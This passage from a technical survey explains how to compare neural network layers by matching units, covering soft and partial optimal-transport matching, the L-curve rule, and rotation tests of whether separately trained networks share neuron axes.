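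$$d_{\mathcal{T}}(X, Y) = \sqrt{\min_{P \in \mathcal{T}(N_x, N_y)} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} \lVert x_i - y_j \rVert^2}.$$

The name comes from shipping problems. Each unit of $X$ is like a warehouse holding $1/N_x$ tons of goods, and each unit of $Y$ is like a warehouse that needs $1/N_y$ tons. The cost of moving a ton is the squared distance between the two units' tuning curves, and $P$ is the shipping plan. All goods must be shipped and every order filled, so with three senders and five receivers, some loads must be split.

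This is again a linear program. Khosla and Williams solve it with the network simplex algorithm, whose running time grows as $n^3 \log n$ for two layers of $n$ units. The algorithm returns a corner of the polytope, so the soft matching has at most $N_x + N_y - 1$ nonzero entries. For layers of 100 and 150 units, it gives nonzero weight to at most 249 of the 15,000 possible pairs.

Geometrically, each unit is a point whose coordinates are its responses to the $M$ stimuli, and a layer is a cloud of equally weighted points in $M$-dimensional space. (CKA and Procrustes distance instead use clouds whose points are stimuli.) The soft matching distance is the 2-Wasserstein distance between two layers' clouds, which is the square root of the smallest possible sum of weight times squared distance when moving the weight of one cloud onto the points of the other. Like all Wasserstein distances, it is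 symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality.

For two layers of equal size, the best plan is a permutation matrix divided by $N$, and

$$d_{\mathcal{P}}(X, Y) = \sqrt{N}\; d_{\mathcal{T}}(X, Y).$$

The factor appears because one-to-one matching sums the squared distances over all $N$ pairs, while soft matching averages them. When two layers differ in size, their distance can be zero even though they are not permutations of each other. Copying every unit in a layer the same number of times leaves the cloud unchanged, so $\{a\}$ and $\{a, a\}$ are at distance 0.

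The correlation version is

$$s_{\mathcal{T}}(X, Y) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{T}(N_x, N_y)} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, x_i^\top y_j,$$

again for centered tuning curves of length one. For equal sizes, this is the matched correlation. Expanding the squared distance gives $\lVert x_i - y_j \rVert^2 = 2 - 2x_i^\top y_j$, and since the entries of $P$ sum to 1,

$$d_{\mathcal{T}}^2 = 2 - 2 s_{\mathcal{T}}.$$

The plan with the lowest cost is therefore also the plan with the highest correlation, and we can convert one number into the other.

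In the earlier example, $X$ has a single unit with weight 1, and half of that weight must go to each unit of $Z$. The score is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$. Comparing $Y$ with $Z$ also gives 0.5, and comparing $X$ with $Y$ gives 0. The corresponding distances are 1, 1 and 1.41.

| Score | Rule for units in $X$ | Rule for units in $Y$ | $X$ to $Z$ | $Z$ to $X$ | $X$ to $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
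| Matched correlation (one-to-one) | One partner each | One partner each | Undefined | Undefined | 0 |
| Semi-matching | One partner each | Any number of partners | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rectangular assignment | One partner each | At most one partner | 1 | Undefined | 0 |
| Soft matching | Equal total weight | Equal total weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) describes soft matching as a symmetric generalization of semi-matching. Removing the column constraint from the transportation polytope lets each row put all its weight on its best partner, which is semi-matching. Relaxing a constraint can only raise the maximum, so $s_{\mathcal{T}} \le s_{\mathcal{R}} \le s_{\text{semi}}$ whenever all three are defined.

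A soft matching score of 0.5 can also be misleading, because $Z$ contains everything that $X$ does. The score drops when neurons are duplicated unevenly. If we compare $\{a, b\}$ with $\{a, a, b\}$, $a$ has half of the weight in the first layer and two thirds in the second. The best plan leaves one sixth of the weight on a mismatched pair, so the score is 0.83. Semi-matching would give 1 in both directions for these layers. When network A in the 45-degree example gained a copy of its color unit, CKA fell only to 0.95.

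People also use the name "soft matching" for slightly different scores. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) finds the same plan $P$, but then uses it to blend the units of one layer and correlates each blend with a unit of the other. From $Z$ to $X$, the blend is $(a + b)/2$, which has a correlation of 0.71 with $a$. From $X$ to $Z$, the average correlation is 0.5. This version therefore depends on direction, and it can count a match between a unit and a blend, while Khosla and Williams's score counts only matches between individual units.

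Soft matching doesn't solve the problem of the sixth face filter. If both layers have the same number of units, the soft plan is the same as the one-to-one plan, so the sixth filter still gets an unrelated partner. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (2026) identifies the requirement to match every unit as a source of spurious pairs and proposes letting some units stay unmatched.

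*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the transport idea from units to whole layers. It finds a soft matching between the layers of two networks while also matching the units within them, so the networks can differ in depth as well as width.

### Centering, scaling and signs

The formulas don't define when two tuning curves count as the same. Subtracting each unit's mean removes constant offsets, which the next layer's bias can absorb. In ReLU layers, skipping this step inflates every score because no activation is negative. For example, two independent ReLU units with zero-mean Gaussian inputs have a correlation of 0, but the cosine between their uncentered tuning curves is about 0.32.

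Scaling is less straightforward. If we scale the matrix as a whole, units with large activations dominate the distance. If we scale every column to length one, we amplify any noise in units that barely respond and count those units as much as any other. Units that never respond have length zero, so we must drop them. Li and colleagues avoided the choice by using correlation, which also fits the symmetries of ReLU networks.

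Scaling the matrix as a whole causes another problem when the layers differ in size. Klabunde and colleagues list centering and scaling to a Frobenius norm of 1 as the preprocessing for soft matching, but fixing the total norm gives units in a wider layer tuning curves with smaller norms. For example, the layers $\{a\}$ and $\{a, a\}$ should be at distance 0 but end up at 0.29. Multiplying each scaled matrix by the square root of its number of units fixes this, as does scaling each column separately.

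All the scores above treat a correlation of −1 as the worst match, even though one unit then determines the other exactly. This suits ReLU, whose symmetry group excludes sign flips, but for tanh, whose group includes them, it makes more sense to use the absolute value of each correlation. The two pairings in the 45-degree example would then tie at 0.71. Khosla and Williams describe their correlation score as running from 0 to 1, but it can be negative when signs are included. For example, comparing $\{a\}$ with $\{-a\}$ gives −1.

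Li and colleagues repeated their matching with mutual information instead of correlation. Mutual information measures how much one unit's activation reveals about the other's, and it can detect nonlinear relationships. In the first layer, seven of the eight best-matched pairs stayed the same. They took this as evidence that correlation is good enough, at least for convolutional networks of this kind.

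In a convolutional layer, we also have to decide what counts as a unit. Each channel applies one filter at many positions in the image. Li and colleagues treat the whole channel as one unit and the positions as extra samples. This keeps the matching problem small. AlexNet's first layer has 96 channels but 290,400 individual activations per image, far too many to match with an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the number of units.

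Williams and colleagues found that distances with stricter alignments needed fewer stimuli to reach a stable value, since more flexible alignments can fit chance patterns in the sample. A permutation-based distance is less able to overfit than a rotation-based one because there are far fewer permutations than rotations.

### Distances built on the ReLU group

It would be natural to put ReLU's symmetry group (permutations with positive rescalings) into the Procrustes formula and minimize over it directly, but Williams and colleagues' proof that the result is a metric requires transformations that preserve distances, and rescalings don't. Godfrey and colleagues instead remove the scale first. They divide each column by its length, find the one-to-one matching distance $\delta$ between the resulting matrices, and define

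$$\mu = 1 - \frac{\delta}{2\sqrt{N}}.$$

They call this $G_{\text{ReLU}}$-Procrustes. Two unit vectors are at most 2 apart, so $\delta$ is at most $2\sqrt{N}$ and the score lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 only if the layers differ by a member of the ReLU group, up to constant offsets.

If $\bar{r}$ is the average cosine between matched columns, this score is $\mu = 1 - \sqrt{(1 - \bar{r})/2}$, so layers with no similarity ($\bar{r} = 0$) score 0.29 rather than 0. Godfrey and colleagues compared 32 pairs of Myrtle CNNs, the small convolutional networks from their rotation experiments, and found average scores of 0.62 at layer 3 and 0.44 at layer 10, which correspond to average cosines of roughly 0.71 and 0.38. With rotations allowed, the scores were 0.77 and 0.51. Some gap is unavoidable because rotations offer many more ways to align two layers, so the gap alone does not show whether the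 networks share axes.

Godfrey and colleagues also used the ReLU group to stitch networks together. They connected the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another, kept both frozen, and trained only the connection between them. The loss in accuracy measures how much the two layers differ functionally. When the connection could only permute and positively rescale the channels, accuracy fell by less than 10% at all but one layer. With an unrestricted affine map (a linear map plus a constant), accuracy was close to that of the original networks. Unlike a correlation, the stitching loss gives little weight to units that don't matter for the task. But it requires training, and it depends on how good a permutation the search finds.

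### Axis-sensitive measures without matching

A measure can respond to rotations without pairing any units. Godfrey and colleagues built one by changing the dot product that linear CKA takes between two stimuli. After scaling every unit's activations to length one, they replaced the sum over units with a maximum:

$$K_{ij} = \max_k \; \tilde{x}_{ik}\, \tilde{x}_{jk},$$

where $\tilde{x}_{ik}$ is unit $k$'s scaled activation for stimulus $i$. They then compare the resulting tables as in ordinary CKA. Renumbering the units doesn't change a maximum, so there is no need to search for a permutation, and the layers can have different sizes.

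The 45-degree example shows why this $G_{\text{ReLU}}$-CKA can detect rotations. The red circle and the red square have a dot product of 0 in both networks. In network A, both stimuli have an activation of 0.5 on the color unit, so the maximum is 0.25. In network B, each stimulus activates a different unit, so the maximum is 0.

One drawback of this measure is that it ignores sign flips, because flipping a unit's sign leaves every product unchanged. $G_{\text{ReLU}}$-Procrustes does not ignore them, despite the shared name. The theory behind CKA also assumes that the comparison between stimuli is a positive semidefinite kernel, meaning it behaves like a dot product in some space. Godfrey and colleagues originally claimed this for the maximum, then corrected the claim after Derek Lim found a counterexample. They suggest $\exp(-c \sum_k |x_k - y_k|)$, where $x$ and $y$ are the responses to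 two stimuli and $c$ is a constant, as a valid kernel with the same symmetries. They tested both ReLU measures only with basic sanity checks.

Sparse component alignment (SCA) takes a different approach. Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*, developed it to compare image models with human brain scans, where the "units" are voxels, small volumes of brain tissue. The procedure is:

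1. Approximate the activation matrix as a product $RW$, where $R$ holds the responses of 20 components to the stimuli and $W$ holds each component's weight in each unit. Both matrices must be nonnegative, and the method favors sparse ones.
2. For each pair of stimuli, record a 1 if the same component responds most strongly to both, and a 0 otherwise.
3. Repeat this 50 times, since the factorization is partly random, and average the tables.
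4. Correlate the averaged table from one system with that from the other.

The final step compares two stimulus-by-stimulus similarity matrices, as in CKA, so it doesn't require matching units or components. The first step makes the method sensitive to axes, because rotating the activations changes which nonnegative components fit the data, although it leaves the responses along the principal components unchanged.

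Marvi and colleagues checked this on simulated data built from sparse components. The SCA score fell further as they rotated the data by larger angles and in more planes. Similarity to the original data stayed high under representational similarity analysis, a common method that compares the distances between stimuli.

SCA can nevertheless be high when two networks have no matching neurons. Suppose one network has a unit for faces and a unit for places, while another has two units that each respond to both, in different proportions. If the factorization recovers a face component and a place component from both networks, SCA will be high. SCA also discards everything about a stimulus except which component responds most to it. Marvi and colleagues also define a component matching score, which pairs the components one to one and averages their correlations. This score keeps more of the response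 profile, but it still compares components rather than neurons.

Their case for components is biological. A downstream neuron can connect to only a small subset of the neurons in the preceding region, so it cannot access the full population response that CKA and Procrustes distance compare. On this view, two stimuli that activate the same sparse component are likely to reach the same downstream neurons. The argument is weaker for a fully connected artificial layer, where every unit can receive input from every unit in the previous layer.

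## Matching when some units have no counterpart

Soft matching, like one-to-one matching, must give every unit a partner, even the sixth face filter. Suppose two layers of six units share five tuning curves, and the sixth unit in each is uncorrelated with all the others. Soft matching pairs these two units and gives a score of 5/6, or 0.83. Optimal transport has this weakness in general. *On making optimal transport robust to all outliers* (2022) explains that it is sensitive to outliers because its constraints force all the mass to move.

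Units with no counterpart are common. Brain recordings contain voxels that mostly measure noise, and separately trained networks may each have units that the others lack. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla address this in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* by fixing in advance how much of the weight must be matched.

### Leaving weight unmatched

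The method adds one parameter, the matched fraction $s$, between 0 and 1. Soft matching requires every row and column of the plan $P$ to reach its full share of the weight. Partial soft matching only forbids them to exceed it:

$$\sum_j P_{ij} \le \frac{1}{N_x}, \qquad \sum_i P_{ij} \le \frac{1}{N_y}, \qquad \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} = s.$$

Among all such plans, we want the one with the lowest cost. Kapoor and colleagues use cosine distance, so for centered tuning curves of length one the lowest cost is

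$$\zeta(s) = \min_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,(1 - x_i^\top y_j).$$

Squared Euclidean distance gave the same results, but this is not an independent check, because the squared distance between unit-length tuning curves is exactly twice their cosine distance.

The average correlation over the matched weight is $r(s) = 1 - \zeta(s)/s$. In the six-unit example, $r(1)$ is 0.83 and $r(5/6)$ is 1.

When both layers have $n$ units and $s = k/n$, the best plan consists of $k$ separate pairs. When the layers differ in size, $s$ is a share of weight, not of units. If $X$ has 120 units and $Y$ has 190, and 100 of them correspond, each true pair can carry at most 1/190 of the weight, so together they carry at most 53%, even though they include 83% of $X$'s units.

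A standard solver for full transport can find the partial plan. Chapel, Alaya and Gasso (2020), in *Partial Optimal Transport with Applications on Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, add a dummy unit with weight $1 - s$ to each layer. Moving weight between a real unit and a dummy has a constant cost $\xi$. Moving weight between the two dummies costs more than any real match, so the best plan matches all the dummy weight to real units. This takes exactly $1 - s$ out of each layer and leaves $s$ to move between real units. The dummies add $2\xi(1 - s)$ to the cost of every such plan, so they don't affect which one is best. Deleting the dummy row and column from the solution gives the exact partial plan.

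### The L-curve rule

Usually nobody knows how many units have a counterpart. Kapoor and colleagues choose $s$ by computing $\zeta(s)$ on an evenly spaced grid and looking for a bend in the curve. In the six-unit example, the cost is 0 up to $s = 5/6$ because there are perfect partners to use. Beyond that point, only the leftover pair remains, and the cost rises to 1/6 at $s = 1$. The bend is at 5/6, the right answer. On the grid, the rule picks the point with the largest second difference,

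$$\zeta(s_{i+1}) - 2\zeta(s_i) + \zeta(s_{i-1}).$$

This is never negative, because the cost curve is convex and made of straight segments, as Phatak, Raghvendra and colleagues (2023) proved in *Computing All Optimal Partial Transports*.

In a simulation with the layer sizes above (120 and 190 units, with 100 signal units in each and the rest noise), the rule discarded 90/190 of the weight and kept 100/190, which is exactly the most the true pairs can carry.

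The bend in the cost curve depends on noise units being far from everything else. Phatak and colleagues quantified this distance requirement. Let $w$ be the total cost of matching all the weight that has a real counterpart, and suppose every outlier is at a cost of at least $Cw/\varepsilon$ from every genuine point, for a small $\varepsilon$ and some $C > 1$. Then the slope of the curve is at most $w/\varepsilon$ just before the true share and at least $Cw/\varepsilon$ just after it. They also saw a jump near the true share in four real datasets, although none of these involved neural activity. The bend may be weak in a neural comparison. A true pair with a correlation of 0.5 costs 0.5 per unit of weight and an unrelated pair costs about 1, so the slope only doubles. If match quality declines gradually from excellent to poor, there may be no bend.

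Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is unreliable on a smooth curve, where all the second differences are small and numerical noise determines which is largest. A typical symptom is a chosen $s$ close to one end of the range. They recommend looking at the curve, checking how sharp the bend is and, if the bend isn't informative, reporting the area under the curve instead of the score at one value of $s$.

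### The triangle inequality

Partial matching is symmetric, but it is no longer a metric. The layers $X = \{a\}$, $Y = \{b\}$ and $Z = \{a, b\}$ from the previous section are a counterexample. At $s = 0.5$, partial matching can match half the weight of the unit in $X$ to the identical unit in $Z$ and leave the rest unmatched, so the cost is 0. The cost between $Y$ and $Z$ is also 0, but the cost between $X$ and $Y$ is 0.5. Two layers with nothing in common are therefore both at distance zero from a third, which is the same fault that semi-matching has. This matters most when clustering many networks.

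Raghvendra, Shirzadian and Zhang (2024), in *A New Robust Partial p-Wasserstein-Based Metric for Comparing Distributions*, restore the triangle inequality by counting unmatched weight toward the distance. Their distance is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which matching all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the weight gives a Wasserstein distance of at most $k\varepsilon$, where $k$ is a constant. For the three layers, with $k = 1$ and unsquared distances between units, halved so that none exceeds 1, it is 0.21 from $X$ to $Z$, 0.21 from $Y$ to $Z$ and 0.41 from $X$ to $Y$. Kapoor and colleagues mention this distance as a possible extension but do not use it.

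### Dropping bad matches always helps the score

A more serious problem for interpretation is that $r(s)$ never falls as $s$ gets smaller. Scaling every entry of the best plan for $s$ by the same factor, so that the total drops to a smaller $t$, gives a valid plan for $t$ with the same average correlation. The best plan for $t$ is therefore at least as good. This holds for any data, including noise.

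Keeping only the best-matched pairs can raise the average correlation substantially, even when the units are unrelated. Suppose two layers each have 100 random, unrelated units, measured on 100 stimuli. The best one-to-one matching of all the units has an average correlation below 0.25, while the best ten pairs average about 0.33. Someone who saw only these two numbers might wrongly conclude that the networks share a well-aligned core.

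So a score of 0.7 at $s = 0.5$ does not show closer similarity than a score of 0.6 at $s = 0.9$. At a minimum, each score needs a baseline computed at the same $s$. One option is to shuffle the stimuli in one layer and repeat the entire procedure, which measures the score that selection produces by chance. Another is to apply a random rotation to one layer, as Kapoor and colleagues did at several values of $s$ to test whether networks share axes.

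*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* scores semi-matching pairs on held-out stimuli. Doing the same here would bring the scores of the ten noise pairs to around zero. Scores at different $s$ would still not be comparable, because real matches also vary in quality and discarding the weaker ones raises the average.

### Choosing between two models

Kapoor and colleagues support the method mainly with a simulation in which soft matching picks the wrong model. The reference layer $X$ has 100 signal units. Model A has counterparts for all 100, plus 60 units of pure noise. Model B has 100 units, 80 of which have a counterpart in $X$. They count A as correct because it shares more of the signal.

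| | Model A | Model B | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft matching | 0.339 | 0.415 | B |
| Partial soft matching, $s$ from the L-curve | 0.715 | 0.645 | A |

The weights explain why soft matching scores B higher. Each of A's units has a weight of 1/160, so the 100 true pairs can account for at most 62.5% of the total. In B, the 80 true pairs can account for up to 80%. Dividing the soft matching scores by these shares gives about 0.54 for A and 0.52 for B, which suggests that the true pairs are about equally good in both models and that A scores lower because noise dilutes its score.

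It is less clear why partial matching scores A higher than B. In an idealized version where every true pair has the same correlation and all other pairs have none, A never scores higher if both models use the same $s$. For any $s$ up to 0.625, both models can fill the plan with true pairs, so they tie. For any larger $s$, A runs out of true pairs first and B scores higher.

In the actual simulation, the pairs vary in quality, and the rule chose $s$ separately for each model. The scores of 0.715 and 0.645 are well above 0.54 and 0.52, so the rule probably discarded some of the weaker true pairs along with the noise. Unless the discarded pairs had negative correlations overall, A's score of 0.715 requires $s$ to be at most about 0.47 (0.339 divided by 0.715), and the same calculation for B gives at most about 0.64. Part of A's lead may therefore come from stricter selection. The simulation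 shows convincingly that noise units can make soft matching misleading, but it is weaker evidence that the partial score ranks models correctly.

A differs from B in coverage, since all of $X$'s units have a counterpart in A and only 80 do in B. The average correlation doesn't measure this, but we can measure it from the plan by counting the units of $X$ that send any weight. With $s$ set to the true share for each model, this count is 100 for A and 80 for B in the idealized version. It would make sense to report the count next to the score.

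### Matching voxels between people

The Natural Scenes Dataset contains fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs. Kapoor and colleagues matched the voxels of two participants in six visual areas, the ventral and dorsal parts of V1, V2 and V3. As they lowered $s$, the average correlation necessarily rose. The kept voxels also had a higher noise ceiling, a measure of how reliably a voxel responds when the same image appears again. The second result is more informative because the matching doesn't use the noise ceiling. They found the same pattern in a second pair of participants.

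They then put the voxels of two areas together and matched them all between participants. Precision is the share of matched voxels whose partner is in the corresponding area. As an alternative to partial matching, they also removed every voxel with a noise ceiling below 0.3 and ran soft matching on the rest. These are six of the 15 combinations, with the share of voxels kept in brackets:

| Areas | Soft matching | Partial soft matching | Noise ceiling of at least 0.3 |
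|---|---|---|---|
| V1d + V2v | 0.881 | 0.971 (71%) | 0.906 (89%) |
| V2d + V3v | 0.833 | 0.971 (42%) | 0.863 (88%) |
| V1v + V1d | 0.839 | 0.905 (76%) | 0.855 (94%) |
| V1v + V2v | 0.677 | 0.680 (99%) | 0.695 (88%) |
| V1v + V3d | 0.882 | 0.890 (98%) | 0.913 (91%) |
| V3v + V3d | 0.814 | 0.822 (99%) | 0.852 (88%) |

Partial matching had higher precision than soft matching in all 15 combinations, but by 0.01 or less in ten of them. The noise-ceiling threshold did better than partial matching in eight combinations, worse in six and the same in one. In seven combinations, the L-curve rule kept 99% of the voxels, which looks like the failure that Kapoor and colleagues warn about, in which the chosen $s$ is at the end of the range. The weak results may therefore be due more to the rule than to partial matching. Unlike partial matching, the threshold needs repeated presentations of each image.

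The large gains come with lower coverage. For V1d and V2v, 97.1% of the kept voxels have a partner in the right area, but these correctly matched voxels make up only about 69% of all voxels, compared with 88% under soft matching. For V2d and V3v, the share falls from 83% under soft matching to 41% under partial matching. Partial matching is the better choice when reliable pairs matter more than finding a partner for as many voxels as possible.

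### Ranking units

Partial matching can also rank the units of a layer by how well they match. The brute-force alternative is to delete each unit in turn, recompute the soft matching, permanently remove the unit whose deletion improves the match most, and repeat with the remaining units. Kapoor and colleagues give the running time as $n^4 \log n$ for $n$ units, but this covers only one round of deletions. Repeating until no units are left adds another factor of $n$. Ranking a layer of 512 units this way would require about 131,000 matchings.

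The two methods were compared on brain data and on two ResNet-18 image classifiers trained on ImageNet from different starting weights. A single partial matching, which runs in $n^3 \log n$ time, selected units with alignment scores nearly identical to those from brute force. Ranking units by their correlations under one soft matching plan takes less computation, but it did far worse and removed units that were important for the alignment.

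The close agreement with brute force is expected. If two layers have equal size $n$ and we keep $k$ units in each, the plans that partial matching searches at $s = k/n$ include every one-to-one matching of the kept units, so brute force can't beat the best of them. The test therefore measures how well partial matching optimizes its own score, not whether the units it keeps do the same job in both networks.

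Kapoor and colleagues say that a complete ranking would still take $n$ separate optimizations. For layers of equal size, it takes only one. Angrick, Conradi and colleagues (2026), in *Computing All Optimal Partial p-Wasserstein Matchings on the Line*, point out that the Hungarian algorithm, a method for assignment problems, finds the best matching of one pair, then of two pairs, and so on up to $n$, in $O(n^3)$ time overall. A unit's partner can change between steps, but once matched, the unit stays matched. The order in which units enter the matching is therefore a full ranking, and the objective values at each step give the whole L-curve.

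### What matched units respond to

To check the matches beyond the stimuli used to find them, Kapoor and colleagues generated maximally exciting images for individual ResNet-18 units. They adjusted the pixels step by step to increase the activation at the center of one channel, with a penalty that favors smooth images. The images were nearly identical in the two networks for units from the top 10% of matches, but clearly different for units from the bottom 10%.

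The similar images are good evidence that some separately trained units detect the same visual pattern. Correlation on photographs is weaker evidence, because units that detect different things, such as fur and dog bodies, could also correlate. But the paper shows only a few examples from a few layers and does not score their similarity. The differing images are less informative, because the images for most random pairs of units would also differ. To show that an unmatched unit is unique to its network, we would have to compare its image with those of all the units in the other network.

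## Do separately trained networks share neuron axes?

In 2015, Li and colleagues found that their separately trained networks reliably learned some of the same features, but not others. Groups of units in different networks often spanned the same low-dimensional subspace with different basis vectors, like networks A and B in the 45-degree example. To find out how much of a layer follows each pattern, we need to know what matched correlation to expect when two networks' axes are unrelated.

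### The rotation test

Khosla and Williams get this comparison by gradually rotating one network's activations away from its neuron axes:

1. Record the activations $X$ and $Y$ of two networks for the same stimuli.
2. Draw a random rotation matrix $Q$, with all rotations equally likely.
3. Compute the fractional powers $Q^\alpha = \exp(\alpha \log Q)$ for values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, using the matrix versions of the exponential and the logarithm.
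4. Rotate $X$ by each of these and compute the soft matching score $s_{\mathcal{T}}(XQ^\alpha, Y)$.

If $Q$ is a 90-degree rotation in two dimensions, $Q^{1/3}$ is a 30-degree rotation. In higher dimensions, a rotation turns several separate planes by different angles, and $Q^\alpha$ multiplies each angle by $\alpha$.

In a whitened layer, where all units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the score starts at 1 if the second network is an exact copy of the first. If the layer is also wide, the score falls to about 0.90 at $\alpha = 0.25$, 0.64 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.30 at $\alpha = 0.75$, and ends near zero. If the second network's activations are instead $XR$, where $R$ is an unrelated random rotation, the table of correlations between the two networks starts as $R$ and becomes $(Q^\alpha)^\top R$ as $\alpha$ increases. Both are uniformly random rotations, so the average score stays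 the same. A steady decline is therefore evidence that the networks share axes.

Khosla and Williams found a steady decline for ResNet20 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points, in both early and late convolutional layers. They also found it when comparing ResNet20 with VGG16, a different convolutional architecture, and when comparing networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100. So the shared axes don't depend on using the same architecture or class labels, although the two datasets contain similar photographs. Khosla and Williams call the bases "similar (though obviously not identical)."

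They also randomly rotated the 64 first-layer filters of an AlexNet to show how rotation changes individual units. Many of the original filters are recognizable edge detectors, but hardly any of the rotated ones are.

### Matched correlations that arise by chance

As noted earlier, the correlations between the units of a whitened layer and those of a randomly rotated copy have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{N}$, but matching picks out the large ones. Let $q_1, \ldots, q_N$ be one unit's correlations with its $N$ candidate partners. For any $t > 0$,

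$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_j q_j]} \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j e^{t q_j}\Big] \le N e^{t^2/2N}.$$

Taking logarithms and choosing $t = \sqrt{2N \ln N}$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j q_j\big] \le \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{N}}.$$

One-to-one matching can't do better than this on average, because two units with the same best partner can't both be matched to it. The formula gives 0.59 for 16 units, 0.36 for 64, 0.16 for 512 and 0.09 for 2,048. These are upper estimates; at 512 units, the average best entry is about 0.13. Scoring the pairs on held-out stimuli doesn't lower this chance level, because the small correlation between each rotated unit and its partner is real.

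We can also estimate how much correlated units raise the chance level. Let $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_N$ be the variances along the layer's principal components, and define the effective dimension as

$$D = \frac{\big(\sum_k \lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}.$$

The effective dimension $D$ equals the number of units $N$ for a whitened layer and is close to 1 if a single component dominates. If the units have equal variance, a randomly rotated unit has a typical correlation of $1/\sqrt{D}$ with an original unit. With 512 units and an effective dimension of 20, that is 0.22, compared with 0.04 for a whitened layer, even before matching selects the best pairs. The formula for whitened layers therefore can't replace rotating the actual activations.

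A layer can also score better than a random rotation when few of its axes are shared. Suppose 10% of the units in a whitened layer of 512 have an exact counterpart in the other network, while the rest have unrelated axes. The matched correlation would be a little over 0.2, and it would decline steadily to a little over 0.1 as we rotated the layer. The rotation test would correctly detect shared axes, even though 90% would not be shared.

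### Matched and rotated scores by layer

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared the original axes with fully rotated ones in every convolutional layer of four image classifiers, using two seeds of each. They took the activation at the center of each channel as the unit's response and averaged the scores over five-fold cross-validation. Using a random position instead of the center gave similar scores by layer. These are the lowest and highest values across layers:

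| Network | ImageNet: original axes | ImageNet: rotated | Difference | CIFAR-100: original axes | CIFAR-100: rotated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20 to 0.72 | 0.15 to 0.58 | 10% to 202% | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.22 to 0.69 | 6% to 51% |
| ResNet50 | 0.23 to 0.79 | 0.14 to 0.74 | 3% to 181% | 0.25 to 0.83 | 0.24 to 0.83 | −3% to 35% |
| VGG16 | 0.29 to 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.60 | 22% to 81% | 0.28 to 0.77 | 0.24 to 0.66 | 6% to 64% |
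| VGG19 | 0.29 to 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.56 | 42% to 90% | 0.27 to 0.76 | 0.23 to 0.68 | 2% to 35% |

Kapoor and colleagues describe the ResNet18 result as a drop of up to 202%. A positive score can't drop by more than 100% without becoming negative, so the percentages only make sense relative to the rotated score. This means that in the layer with the largest drop, the score on the original axes was about three times the rotated one.

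Almost every layer scored higher on its original axes than on rotated ones. But the rotated scores were often high, reaching 0.83 in the CIFAR-100 ResNet50, so a matched correlation of 0.8 is not by itself evidence of shared axes. Scores on the original axes were highest in the earliest layers and declined with depth. A correlation of 0.8 means that one unit accounts for 64% of the other's variance, compared with 4% at 0.2.

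Networks can share axes even when they are trained without labels. Kapoor and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet50 networks trained with MoCo, a self-supervised method that learns from unlabeled images, and the rotation reduced the mean score by about 15%. In vision transformers, however, rotation caused no statistically significant change in the scores for the class token, a residual-stream vector that gathers information from the whole image.

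An average can hide large differences between units. In *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, Kapoor, Williams and Khosla therefore repeated the rotation test on two ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 networks while lowering the fraction of units that had to match. Rotation reduced the score at every matched fraction and in every convolutional layer, so even the best-matched units depend on the original axes. This is less surprising than the same result would be for the other units, because a few strong pairs could by themselves produce the decline for the full layer. Testing how far the sharing extends would require removing the best pairs and rotating the remaining units.

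### Training stage and data shift

Kapoor and colleagues also tracked similarity during training. Most of it appeared within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), well before the networks reached their best accuracy. Similarity changed little in the earliest convolutional layers, and in some it fell slightly. Comparing each checkpoint with a fully trained network gave the same pattern.

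They then tested the ImageNet networks on 17 altered image sets, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy images. The early layers remained about as similar as on ordinary photographs, but the later layers diverged. The later layers diverged less on the image sets where the networks were more accurate.

Kapoor and colleagues measured both effects with Procrustes distance, so the results describe shared geometry. The neuron axes may converge at a different point in training. The data shift result still limits how well units can be matched, because no pairing of units can align two late layers better than the best rotation or reflection.

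Altered images would also make a good test of individual pairs of units. A fur detector and a dog-body detector, for example, should respond differently to silhouettes, which show no fur. Two units that stay correlated across very different kinds of images are much more likely to detect the same thing.

### Width and untrained networks

Brown and colleagues asked how close the matched correlation is to 1 and reached a more negative conclusion. They trained pairs of ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10 at widths from standard to 32 times standard, and the matched correlation, averaged over layers, stayed nearly constant. In theory, two infinitely wide networks would have the same units because the randomness of the starting weights averages out, but these networks were far from that limit.

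This was unexpected because of earlier work on linear mode connectivity. That work reorders the units of one network to match the other, then moves in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measures how much the error rises along the way. In wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, the error rises by less than two percentage points, which suggests that the networks might be permuted copies of each other. (For ImageNet, the rise also shrinks with width but remains large.)

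Brown and colleagues ran two controls that point to a different explanation. The rise in error shrinks with width even when they don't reorder the units, and averaging a trained network's weights with random weights of the same size does less damage in wider networks. Wide networks apparently tolerate noise better, so they can also tolerate being mixed with a network whose units are different. A low error along the line between two networks therefore isn't good evidence that their units match.

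The constant matched correlation is consistent with the rotation results, because the same score can be far enough below 1 to rule out a unique basis and still be higher than a random rotation's score, which rules out completely arbitrary axes. In a whitened layer, the chance level falls as width increases, so a constant score would mean that wider networks are further above chance. We can't tell whether this is true of these networks without the rotated scores at each width, because the effective dimension of a trained layer may grow much more slowly than the number of units.

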